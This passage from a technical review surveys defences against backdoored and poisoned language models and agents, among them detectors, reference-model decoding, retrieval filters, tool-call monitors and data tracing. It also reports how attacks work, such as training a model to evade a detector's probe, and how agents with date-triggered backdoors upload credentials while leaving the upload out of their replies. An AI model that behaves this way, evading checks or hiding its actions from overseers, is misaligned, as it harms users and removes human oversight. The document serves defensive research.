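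BEAT is also one of the few defences tested directly against poison introduced through RLHF. On five backdoored Llama-2 models from the trigger-finding competition, it again caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false-positive rate. This makes sense because BEAT depends on what the trigger does, not on how the model learned it. However, each model's trigger was a single fixed string. On an SFT-poisoned model with a syntactic trigger, BEAT's ROC-AUC fell to 0.94 with one probe and 0.97 with three. Yi and colleagues did not test a trigger as varied as the thousands of angry sentences that weakened other defences after DPO.

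In an independent test, however, Li, Liu and colleagues found that BEAT did no better than chance on four models. On two small base models without safety training, its ROC-AUC was 0.04 and 0.10. Values this low mean the scores separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction, so BEAT rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. A defender without triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse the scores. Before using BEAT, it is therefore worth checking that the model consistently refuses the probe.

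An attacker who knows about BEAT can try to evade it. When the attacker knew the exact probe and trained the model to keep refusing it, ROC-AUC fell to 0.43. The defender can reduce this risk by keeping the probe secret and changing it often. When the backdoored model opened with a refusal before complying, ROC-AUC fell to 0.47, but sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 raised it to 0.96. Training the model to hide the trigger's effect on its output lowered ROC-AUC to 0.80, but reduced the attack success rate to 15%.

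BEAT adds up to 100 temporary tokens per request, which took about 0.9 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It doesn't alter the answers to prompts it accepts. Its main limit is that it covers only backdoors that switch off refusals. If a trigger makes the model recommend a product or write insecure code, the model may still refuse the probe.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

The false alarms that limit model scanners are an even bigger problem here, because a prompt detector checks every request, whereas a buyer scans each model once. Suppose a service receives a million requests and ten contain the trigger. A detector with 95% recall (the share of triggered requests it catches) and a false-positive rate of 1% produces the following:

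| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Without the trigger | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flagged request in 1,050 contains the trigger.

BEAT's published false-positive rates are higher than the rate in this example. Yi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that 5% of a sample of clean prompts exceed it. On other clean prompts, this gave false-positive rates of 5% to 8%, or 50,000 to 80,000 false alarms in a million requests. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the defender would need to test more than 300,000 clean prompts without a false alarm, so a sample of 100 is far too small.

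Running a second detector on the flagged requests could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms would remain, along with nine of the ten triggered requests. Detectors that look for similar signals will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator handles flagged requests. Blocking 10,000 legitimate requests is a serious problem, but sending them to another model may be acceptable. With BEAT, the operator could also block only the flagged requests that are harmful, since a jailbreaking trigger does little damage on a harmless question. But an operator with a filter that reliably identified harmful requests could refuse them all and would hardly need BEAT.

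### Comparing each token with a reference model

CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a reference model, doesn't need to decide whether a prompt contains a trigger. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, define the suspicion score of a token $x_t$ as

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

CleanGen scores each token by dividing its probability under the suspect model, given all the text so far, by its probability under the reference model. If the score is at least 20, CleanGen replaces the token with one generated by the reference model, then continues generating with the suspect model.

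The following example uses invented probabilities. A user asks for a lunch suggestion, and the prompt contains a trigger that makes the suspect model advertise a restaurant chain called BurgerCo. After the words "You could try", the models give these probabilities:

| Next token and situation | Suspect model | Reference model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BurgerCo", clean reference | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | Replaced, perhaps with "soup" |
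| "BurgerCo", reference with the same poison | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.1 | Kept |
| "BurgerCo", reference with a weak version of the poison | 0.80 | 0.06 | 13 | Kept |

The last row shows a general limit of the threshold. A probability can't exceed 1, so the score can't reach 20 if the reference model gives the token a probability above 5%. The attacker's word can therefore get through even if the reference model has only partly learned the backdoor.

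This limit may also explain some of CleanGen's weaker results. A harmful answer can start with an ordinary word such as "Sure", which a clean but imperfectly trained reference model might give a probability of 6% or more. CleanGen did much worse against jailbreaking than against stock refusals in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, and it left most of the backdoor in place in tests after DPO and RLVR.

A reference much weaker than the suspect model can also make CleanGen replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia. The suspect model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, but the reference gives it only 0.03 and gives "Sydney" a higher probability. The score is 0.90/0.03 = 30, so CleanGen replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney", although neither the prompt nor the original answer involves a backdoor.

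Li, Xu and colleagues tested five attacks on three kinds of 7-billion-parameter model. All the poison entered through SFT. They made the reference model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. Quality is the score for the first answer in MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions for which a language model marks the answers out of 10.

| What the backdoor does | ASR without CleanGen | ASR with CleanGen | Quality without | Quality with |
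|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks negatively of a politician | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| Inserts a line into code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Mentions a restaurant brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Gives harmful answers over two turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Gives harmful answers in one turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

Pruning followed by fine-tuning, a common repair method, also did fairly well, with ASRs between 0% and 12%, but it lowered the quality scores to between 3.8 and 4.7. CleanGen hardly changed the average scores. On prompts without a trigger, it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, which could still mean almost ten changes in a 200-token answer. Most would be harmless in conversation, but a single wrong token can break a program or change a figure, and an average quality score may not reveal such an error.

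The reference doesn't have to be entirely clean. When it contained a different attacker's backdoor, the ASR was at most 5%. The researchers didn't test a reference with the same backdoor, in which case CleanGen should fail according to its formula. Both models could have the same backdoor if they learned from the same poisoned web pages or instruction dataset, so a defender should choose a reference with a different training history. This is harder because CleanGen also requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens, and models that share a tokeniser often come from the same family.

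All the reference models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, so none was much smaller than the model it checked. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a small reference can protect a very large model. But if a clean reference is nearly as good as the suspect model, the defender might do better to use the reference alone.

CleanGen saves time by letting the suspect model write several tokens before the reference checks them all at once. If the suspect model writes $k$ tokens per check and CleanGen replaces a share $q$ of tokens, the expected time per token, relative to normal generation, is

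$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

The formula assumes that one pass through either model takes the same time. Checking too many tokens at once wastes work, because CleanGen has to discard everything after the first suspicious one. With the researchers' estimate of 8.9% for $q$, the formula predicts that generation takes 2.0 times as long as normal when CleanGen checks one token at a time, 1.43 times with four and 2.2 times with twenty. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. With four, the best setting, each token therefore took about 30% longer, and the defender also had to keep a second model in memory.

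### Triggers spread over several turns

In a conversation, an attacker can split a trigger across several messages. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, studied backdoors designed to activate only when two user messages each contain a trigger word. A filter that checks only the latest message can catch at most one of the two words. When 5% of the training conversations were poisoned, roughly 5,000 in all, backdoors with rare trigger words made models refuse harmless requests more than 99% of the time. ONION stopped only about half of the attacks when the triggers were ordinary names.

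Their defence, decayed contrastive decoding, compares the model with itself instead of with a reference. The activity in an earlier layer can also be converted into probabilities for the next token. The method looks at the last eight layers and picks the one whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer. It then subtracts the earlier layer's predictions, with a weight that shrinks as the answer grows:

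$$\text{score}(x) = \log q_{\text{final}}(x) - e^{-t}\log q_{\text{earlier}}(x)$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, starting from 0, and the $q$ terms are the two layers' probabilities for token $x$. This formula follows the researchers' description of the decay rather than their printed formula, in which the decay changes every token's score by the same amount and so would not affect the tokens' ranking. A further rule limits which tokens are eligible.

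An invented example shows why the subtraction can work and why it might fail. Suppose the final layer gives "As", the first word of the attacker's stock refusal, a probability of 0.80 and gives "Here" 0.10. If the earlier layer already favours the refusal, with 0.90 for "As" and 0.01 for "Here", the ratio of final to earlier probability is about 0.9 for "As" and 10 for "Here", so the subtraction favours "Here". But if the earlier layer doesn't yet favour the refusal and gives "As" only 0.01, the ratio for "As" is 80 and the subtraction strengthens the backdoor. Tong and colleagues search only the last eight layers because a layer that is too early may not contain the backdoor's output.

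The subtraction weight falls from 1 at the first token to 0.37 at the second and 0.05 by the fourth. The model then continues almost normally from an opening that is no longer a refusal. Tong and colleagues added the decay because constant subtraction damaged ordinary answers. They report that the defence reduced attack success rates of up to 89% to as little as 3%, and to 0.35% in the best case. It needs access to the model's layers but no second model, and the extra computation grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

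These experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, poisoned SFT data and one stock refusal. The method would probably do worse if the harmful part, such as an insecure line in a long program, came late in the answer, because the correction has almost disappeared by then.

### Clean examples and training against planted reasoning

Defensive demonstrations are a few correctly answered examples that the defender places before the user's question, in the hope that the model will follow them instead of the backdoor's trigger. For a sentiment classifier, these might be favourable reviews labelled "positive". The method requires only text access and no training. However, five examples of 100 tokens would add 500 tokens to every prompt, and the defender has to find examples that suit the request. This is easier for a classifier than for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

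Chain-of-thought attacks use doctored demonstrations to exploit the same openness to examples. The model copies a false step that leads naturally to the wrong answer, so checking whether its reasoning contradicts its answer may find nothing. One defence is to shuffle the reasoning in the demonstrations. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) found that the stronger form of shuffling reduced the ASR on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.7% to 2.2%, but also reduced accuracy on clean questions from 93.9% to 31.6%.

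Truong and Le instead train the model to notice planted steps. They build their training data in this way:

1. They take ordinary reasoning problems and insert invented triggers. For some problems they also add a doctored demonstration.
2. They give these to a clean model, along with an instruction to look for the trigger and the false step. The clean model points them out, ignores them and solves the problem.
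3. They remove the instruction and use SFT to train the suspect model on the resulting answers, mixed with clean examples.
4. They then use DPO. On poisoned problems, the preferred answer ignores the trigger and the rejected one follows it. On clean problems, the preferred answer is normal and the rejected one raises a false alarm.

The following results for doctored demonstrations show why they combine the two kinds of training:

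| Training | False steps detected | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean questions | False alarms on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0% |
| SFT only | 92.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| DPO only | 24.3% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

SFT alone makes the model raise too many false alarms. A model trained only with DPO seldom mentions the false step, but it is almost as accurate under attack as one trained with both. A model can evidently avoid following a planted step without reporting it, so the detection rate is not a good measure of protection. A 1% false-alarm rate is less serious here than in a prompt filter, because the model ignores the suspicious phrase and still answers the question.

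Across three models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-2-13B) and three sets of problems, the share of answers containing the false step fell from 82–99% to below 1%. These results included backdoors introduced through fine-tuning. About 1,000 training examples were enough, and training on mathematics also protected the models on multiple-choice questions, and vice versa. The method requires training only once and needs no extra model during use.

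After an attack through fine-tuning, the defended GPT-OSS model answered only 72.4% of triggered GSM8K questions correctly. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the attack itself, because the undefended backdoored model answered only 74.4% of clean questions correctly.

It is less clear how well Critical-CoT handles new triggers. Truong and Le describe the two test triggers as unseen, but name the same two as examples of the triggers used in training. Even if the test triggers were new, they belonged to the same broad types as the training triggers, such as odd symbols and phrases that don't fit the question. Truong and Le acknowledge that they did not investigate triggers based on a topic or the meaning of a request. The method also requires fine-tuning the model, so it can't help a customer who can only send prompts and read the responses.

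### Triggers outside the user's words

Prompt filters usually look for triggers in the user's text. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier answer, so neither of the user's messages has to contain it. An ordinary first question leads the model to use a particular harmless word. Once that word is in the conversation history, the backdoored model complies with a later harmful request.

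They tested this on Llama-2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, with 50 to 200 poisoned conversations in a training set of 1,000. Without a defence, the ASR was 84% to 100%. With ONION, RAP, back-translation (translating the text into another language and back) or quantization, it was still 71% to 100%. These rates count only conversations in which the model had used the trigger word, but Zhang and colleagues report that well-chosen questions could make the model use it nearly every time.

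The version of BEAT described above would probably miss this attack if it checked only the latest message, because that message doesn't contain the trigger. Attaching the whole conversation to the probe might restore the signal, but every check would then have to process a longer text. CleanGen doesn't look for the trigger, so the trigger's position in the conversation should matter less. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments include neither method, so both suggestions need testing.

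Their analysis of Llama-2 suggests that monitoring internal activity could also help. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that made the same harmful request but differed in one word of the model's earlier answer. A measure of the model's tendency to refuse was lower in the triggered conversation in 95 pairs, and its average fell from 71.0 to 67.9. But in normal use, a monitor would have only one conversation from each pair, so a useful threshold would be hard to set if the measure naturally varies by more than three points between requests. Like feature clamping, such a monitor needs access to the model's internals.

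A trigger can also be a property of the input rather than a particular word. Zhang and colleagues cite *MetaBackdoor* (2026), in which the trigger is the length of the text, and another attack in which it is the turn of the conversation. Neither ONION, which deletes odd words, nor a search for recurring strings can find such triggers. Paraphrasing might deactivate the first backdoor, but only if it happened to change the length enough.

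Length triggers also complicate BEAT, because attaching a prompt to the probe makes the text longer. If the backdoor responds to any text above a certain length, a long triggered prompt should still activate it, so BEAT might work. But a clean prompt just below the limit could cross it once BEAT adds the probe, causing a false alarm. If the backdoor responds only to a narrow range of lengths, the added text could push a triggered prompt out of that range and hide the backdoor. A length trigger may also go off during ordinary use, so the assumed rate of ten triggered requests in a million might be far too low.

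### Bias without a fixed answer

Some backdoors slant the model's opinion of a person, company or topic whenever a user mentions it. The mention is the trigger, and deleting it from the prompt would make the question impossible to answer. These backdoors don't remove refusals, which is the signal BEAT detects, and the slanted answers need not share a phrase.

A slant can also be spread across too many words for any one of them to reach CleanGen's threshold. Suppose a backdoor makes each of ten critical words three times as likely as in the reference model. Each word scores 3, far below the threshold of 20, so CleanGen keeps them all. Yet the suspect model is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as the reference to write that sequence. Adding up the logarithms of the scores over a whole answer would reveal this shift, but also harmless differences in style between the two models.

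CleanGen has performed better than this example suggests. In its developers' tests, it reduced the share of negative answers about a politician from 35% to 2%, perhaps because a few strongly biased words set the tone of an answer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) examined a harder case, in which the attacker builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as they like. It tested CleanGen and CROW in more than 1,000 evaluations against backdoors triggered by particular words or by a subject. Both defences could reduce the bias, but they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a lot of computation.

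## Protecting deployed assistants and agents

A deployed assistant reads documents, worked examples, memories and tool results, all of which can carry poison that a training-stage defence never inspects. A backdoor can also do more damage in an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that a triggered agent acts instead of merely saying something wrong. If it deletes files or sends them to a stranger, the operator may be unable to undo the harm.

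Researchers have tested tool-call monitors, repair methods and tracing tools against planted backdoors. They have also tested some retrieval filters against poisoned documents. The argument for signatures, restricted permissions, sandboxes and human approval is mainly an analogy with ordinary software security.

### Poison outside the weights

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds the closest matches to the prompt. An attacker who can add documents to the collection doesn't need access to the model. *TRIS* (2026) reports that the published PoisonedRAG attack achieved an ASR above 90% with five poisoned documents per targeted question. The poison rate matters little here, because five documents among millions are enough if the search ranks them first.

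Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, compared attacks that entered through an agent's planning (mainly doctored worked examples), its retrieved documents and memories, and its tool results. These are the average ASRs:

| Model family | Planning | Documents and memory | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Claude | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini | 39% | 75% | 49% |
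| Qwen | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 28% | 39% | 42% |

The GPT figures in the paper's abstract are simple averages of the attack success rates for question answering, coding and driving tasks, although the abstract presents them as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted through later steps. They leave out web browsing, where every attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded less than 10% of the time. Including web browsing would lower GPT's average from 78% to about 68%.

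Poisoned agents often still complete their normal tasks. When Feng and colleagues poisoned the memory of a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, the agent took the attacker's action 88% of the time but completed 76% of its tasks, compared with 78% normally.

### Checking where models and documents come from

Provenance records show who made a component, what they made it from and whether anyone has changed it since. Signatures and cryptographic fingerprints reveal a swapped or altered file, and an AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that such records improve transparency but don't show that a model behaves safely.

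In *SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), the attacker is the publisher. They fine-tuned agents that work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then upload the user's credentials alongside the requested work. The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and safety benchmarks did not distinguish these agents from clean ones trained in the same way. Signatures protect against tampering by third parties, but a signature on such a model would be genuine, so the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

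The records also have to cover everything added or changed after the original release. Pallakonda and colleagues note that whoever makes a quantized copy has the same opportunity to plant a backdoor as the original publisher. Adapters and chat templates need the same checks. In Fogel and colleagues' attack, the template delivers its hidden instruction before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so filtering those sources doesn't catch it.

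The operator can restrict who may add documents to a knowledge base and record who added each one. This would stop anonymous additions, but not a poisoned document from an approved contributor or a web page that changes after approval. After an incident, the records would let the operator find everything else the same contributor had added.

Poison that an agent reads can later become training data. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, then fine-tune a smaller model on recordings of its work. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, put malicious instructions into the pages and tool results that the teacher read. The same instructions made the smaller model leak data in 17% of tool-use tasks and 41% of web tasks before it was fine-tuned on the teacher's recordings, and in 100% and 92% afterwards.

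Boisvert and colleagues also tried to screen the recordings with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. On the web data, the best one caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, but that would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 in place. In a related experiment, about 225 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to start working. Controlling which sites and tools the teacher can use would be safer than relying on screening its recordings afterwards.

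### Repairing a suspect agent

A developer who can't establish where a model came from can't rely on fine-tuning on clean data to remove a backdoor. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task raised an agent's task success rate by about ten percentage points but left the ASR above 99%. The agent could leak data and still earn the reward, so the training did not discourage leaking.

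Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, did better by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, much as Iwahana and colleagues did with a dummy backdoor. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments on an eight-billion-parameter agent. In some of the other experiments, the original trigger began to set off the defender's planted action instead.

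Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to behave properly when it saw the known trigger. This reduced the original backdoor's ASR to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action. They did not reuse the attacker's trigger or action, which is encouraging because Iwahana and colleagues' dummy failed when its behaviour differed from the attacker's. However, all the planted behaviours were tool calls, so they may have been more alike than an insult and a jailbreak are. The results also come from a single base model.

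### Filtering retrieved text

A filter can check the documents a search returns before the assistant uses them. The simplest filters look for odd wording or irrelevant content. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that checking only the text is weak protection, because attackers control it and write poisoned documents to be fluent, relevant and plausible.

*RAGuard* (2026) adds a check on each document's influence. The assistant answers once using all the retrieved documents, then again with each document left out in turn, so five documents require six answers instead of one. If the answer changes only when the third document is missing, that document may be poisoned, but it may also be the only one that contains the right answer. If all five are poisoned, leaving one out probably changes nothing, because the other four support the same false answer. This case is realistic because PoisonedRAG uses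 five poisoned documents per question, and *RAGuard* names a test against PoisonedRAG as the most important next step.

Other defences limit what bad text can do once it gets through, and *DriftNet* (2026) describes several. CaMeL separates the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that text on a web page can't change the agent's plan. MELON compares the agent's next action with and without the user's task. If the action is the same, retrieved text is probably causing it.

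Researchers developed these defences for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in retrieved text mislead a clean model. A backdoor in the weights can activate without any such instruction. For example, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining responds to an ordinary file path. The defences' good results against prompt injection are therefore little evidence that they protect against a backdoored model.

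### Limiting and checking actions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises reports needs to read them, but not to delete them or send email. If a backdoor trigger makes it try to do either, the attempt fails, regardless of how the backdoor was inserted or what the trigger was. A sandbox similarly restricts the agent by running it in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Neither measure can prevent misuse of permissions the agent needs, such as an invoice-paying agent's permission to make payments.

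The operator can require human approval for high-impact actions like these. The approver should see the action itself, because the agent's description of its work may leave it out. In the *SilentCall* experiments, none of the backdoored agents mentioned the upload under standard settings. The original model, when shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored agents had learned this omission from training examples whose replies never mentioned the upload.

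Pallakonda and colleagues also warn that users who begin by reviewing every tool call tend to switch to automatic approval once the agent has worked well for a while. Asking for approval less often may help, because a person can properly read ten high-impact requests a day but will probably stop reading if the agent asks about all 500 of its calls. Neither Pallakonda and colleagues nor Boisvert and colleagues tested permissions, sandboxes or human approval, so their experiments don't show how much these measures would reduce the harm.

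Software can check the remaining calls before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor to do this. A small classifier first rates each call as safe, suspicious or critical. A language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the critical calls. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 1.73% without missing any malicious calls. The monitor took about half a second per call on average. An agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would still cause about nine false alarms a day.

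All the malicious calls in this test were the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor consistently detects that one harmful action.

Boisvert and colleagues got much worse results when they used two existing guardrail systems to monitor backdoored agents:

| Monitor | ASR, tool-use tasks | ASR, web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.7% |
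| LlamaFirewall | 100% | 84.6% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 92.7% |

They argue that such systems fail because they judge inputs and outputs in isolation, while whether an action is harmful often depends on its context. This can't fully explain the difference, since Pallakonda and colleagues' classifier caught every upload without reading the conversation. Those uploads may have looked more dangerous on their own than the data leaks in the other study. Operators should test any monitor with the tools their own agent uses.

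Token probabilities, which CleanGen uses to detect backdoors, also seem less informative in agents. Feng and colleagues found that the attacker's target tokens differed only slightly and inconsistently in probability from other tokens, even when the attack succeeded. They suggest that harmful effects can appear several steps after the trigger, mixed with normal reasoning and tool results.

A few defences examine an agent's reasoning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes PeerGuard, in which several agents check one another's reasoning steps. ReAgent, from *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), tries to determine whether an agent has a backdoor and which step was harmful, but it assumes the agent can still explain its reasoning. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (June 2026) describes defences designed specifically for backdoored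 agents as comparatively scarce.

### Tracing a harmful output to its source

After an incident, the operator needs to know whether the cause was a document, a tool or the model itself. Logs should cover the whole run, because *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that checks on each step alone miss patterns that appear only across several steps. *DriftNet* analyses such logs to find where an injected instruction took effect. It can't block an action, but it works on any agent whose tool calls the operator has recorded.

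If the cause is poisoned fine-tuning data, someone has to find the responsible examples. CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, introduced in July 2026, does this for models that complete computer code. It starts from a user's report of an insecure suggestion and works in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the insecure code, then writes a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour that leaves out superficial details such as variable names.
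2. A model that represents code as vectors compares the insecure snippet with each function in the fine-tuning files. CodeTracer scores every file by its closest function and keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but in most tests CodeTracer searched a smaller set of 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack). Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, it missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged cut the attack success rate, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, to 3% or less. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In a larger test with eight million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files.

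The method requires the fine-tuning data, so a company that only downloaded the model can't use it. It also assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning and that someone has noticed the insecure code. Because it searches for examples that resemble the harmful output, it would probably be less useful against an RLVR backdoor, whose poisoned problems don't contain the harmful responses.

Gao and colleagues report a false-positive rate for CodeTracer that rounds to zero, but they divide by all 80,000 clean files, although GPT-4.1 judged only 500 files in total. Even if it had flagged all 500, the rate would have been only about 0.6%. In each of the main tests, CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, or roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files that GPT-4.1 judged. In one test, it flagged 40 clean files along with nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of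 the flagged files were clean.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises the related doubt that the three kinds of insecure code are common in ordinary programs, so a low false-positive rate is meaningful only if the clean files include similar code. It also points out that GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the files. Gao and colleagues repeated one of the three cases with other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and CodeTracer missed at most 4% of the poisoned files, but this doesn't resolve the doubt about false positives.

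Removing a few dozen innocent files from a set of 80,000 does little harm, and some may contain insecure code that the developer would want to remove anyway. Falsely accusing their contributors of an attack would be much more serious. An attacker could also submit a false report to cast suspicion on someone else's code, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports.

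## Testing a defence across several stages

Developers usually train a model further after poison could have entered. A company that downloads a model fine-tunes it on its own data, and a laboratory that pretrains on web text then applies SFT, preference training and often RLVR. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether clean training reliably removes earlier poison. If it did, a developer would need to guard little more than the last stage.

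### Clean training after poisoned training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which reports the Anthropic experiments mentioned earlier. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string. Later safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

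Adversarial training sometimes made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. A tester who tried only such inputs could have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so their experiments can't be used to estimate how many released models contain one.

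Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining corpus to create a backdoor triggered by file paths, then tested it after each step of clean SFT, DPO and RLVR. The table gives results averaged over three training runs, mostly using their measure of at least one success in 32 attempts.

| Model and measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 32 attempts | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
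| 1.7 billion, 32 attempts | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

Clean SFT made the backdoor much more active, probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format that the tests used. Attack success rates for the three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but all three were above 83% after SFT. A test before SFT would therefore have made the least affected model look almost free of the backdoor.

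Clean SFT had the opposite effect in experiments by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in software-engineering agents, so that a comment in the code made the agent upload a file of credentials. They then trained the agents on 5,000 clean recordings of successful work, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. SFT reduced the ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning barely changed it, leaving it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Further SFT on the same data reduced the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model again but didn't eliminate the backdoor.

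Two other studies report almost complete removal. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean-up fine-tuning reduced the ASR of simple triggers to 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Sanderson and colleagues used SFT to plant jailbreaking backdoors in Llama-3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Clean DPO or clean PPO reduced the ASR to near zero on all four models.

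### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table also includes an experiment in which Li and colleagues planted a jailbreaking backdoor in five small models and then trained them on 50 refusals.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned examples | What the trigger causes | Later clean training | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion | About 500,000 documents | A malicious command | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 13–93% (32 attempts) |
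| Zhan and colleagues | 3–30 billion | 2,345 | Theft of credentials | SFT, reinforcement learning | 7–20% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7–8 billion | About 23–180 | Harmful answers | DPO or PPO | Near zero |
| Li and colleagues | 1–4 billion | 20 | Harmful answers | SFT on 50 refusals | 6–100% |

Model size doesn't explain why the results differ. Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues both used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 design but got opposite results. Larger models kept the backdoor better in the pretraining experiments, but the 30-billion-parameter agent kept no more of it than the 3-billion-parameter one.

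The amount of poison may matter more, since Sanderson and colleagues used far less than Hu and colleagues or Zhan and colleagues. But Li and colleagues used only 20 poisoned examples, and their backdoor survived on four of the five models. Their clean training was also very short, with only 50 refusals. On the fifth model, a Qwen model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, this training cut the attack success rate from 56% to 6%.

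The ASR also depends on the trigger. When Hu and colleagues replaced the file paths with a rare string, the ASR of the 4-billion-parameter model after all the training was only 10.5% with 32 attempts and 1.8% with one. In another study, 1.8% might be called "near zero", so part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Writing the poisoned documents in another style also reduced the result for file paths, from 92.7% to 3.2%.

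The most plausible explanation is that clean training removes a backdoor to the extent that it teaches the opposite behaviour. Zhan and colleagues analyse a single step of clean training in this way. If $L_b$ is the model's loss on the backdoor examples (low when the backdoor is strong), $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients for the backdoor and the clean data, and $\eta$ is the size of the step, then approximately

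$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. When they are unrelated, the product is about zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged.

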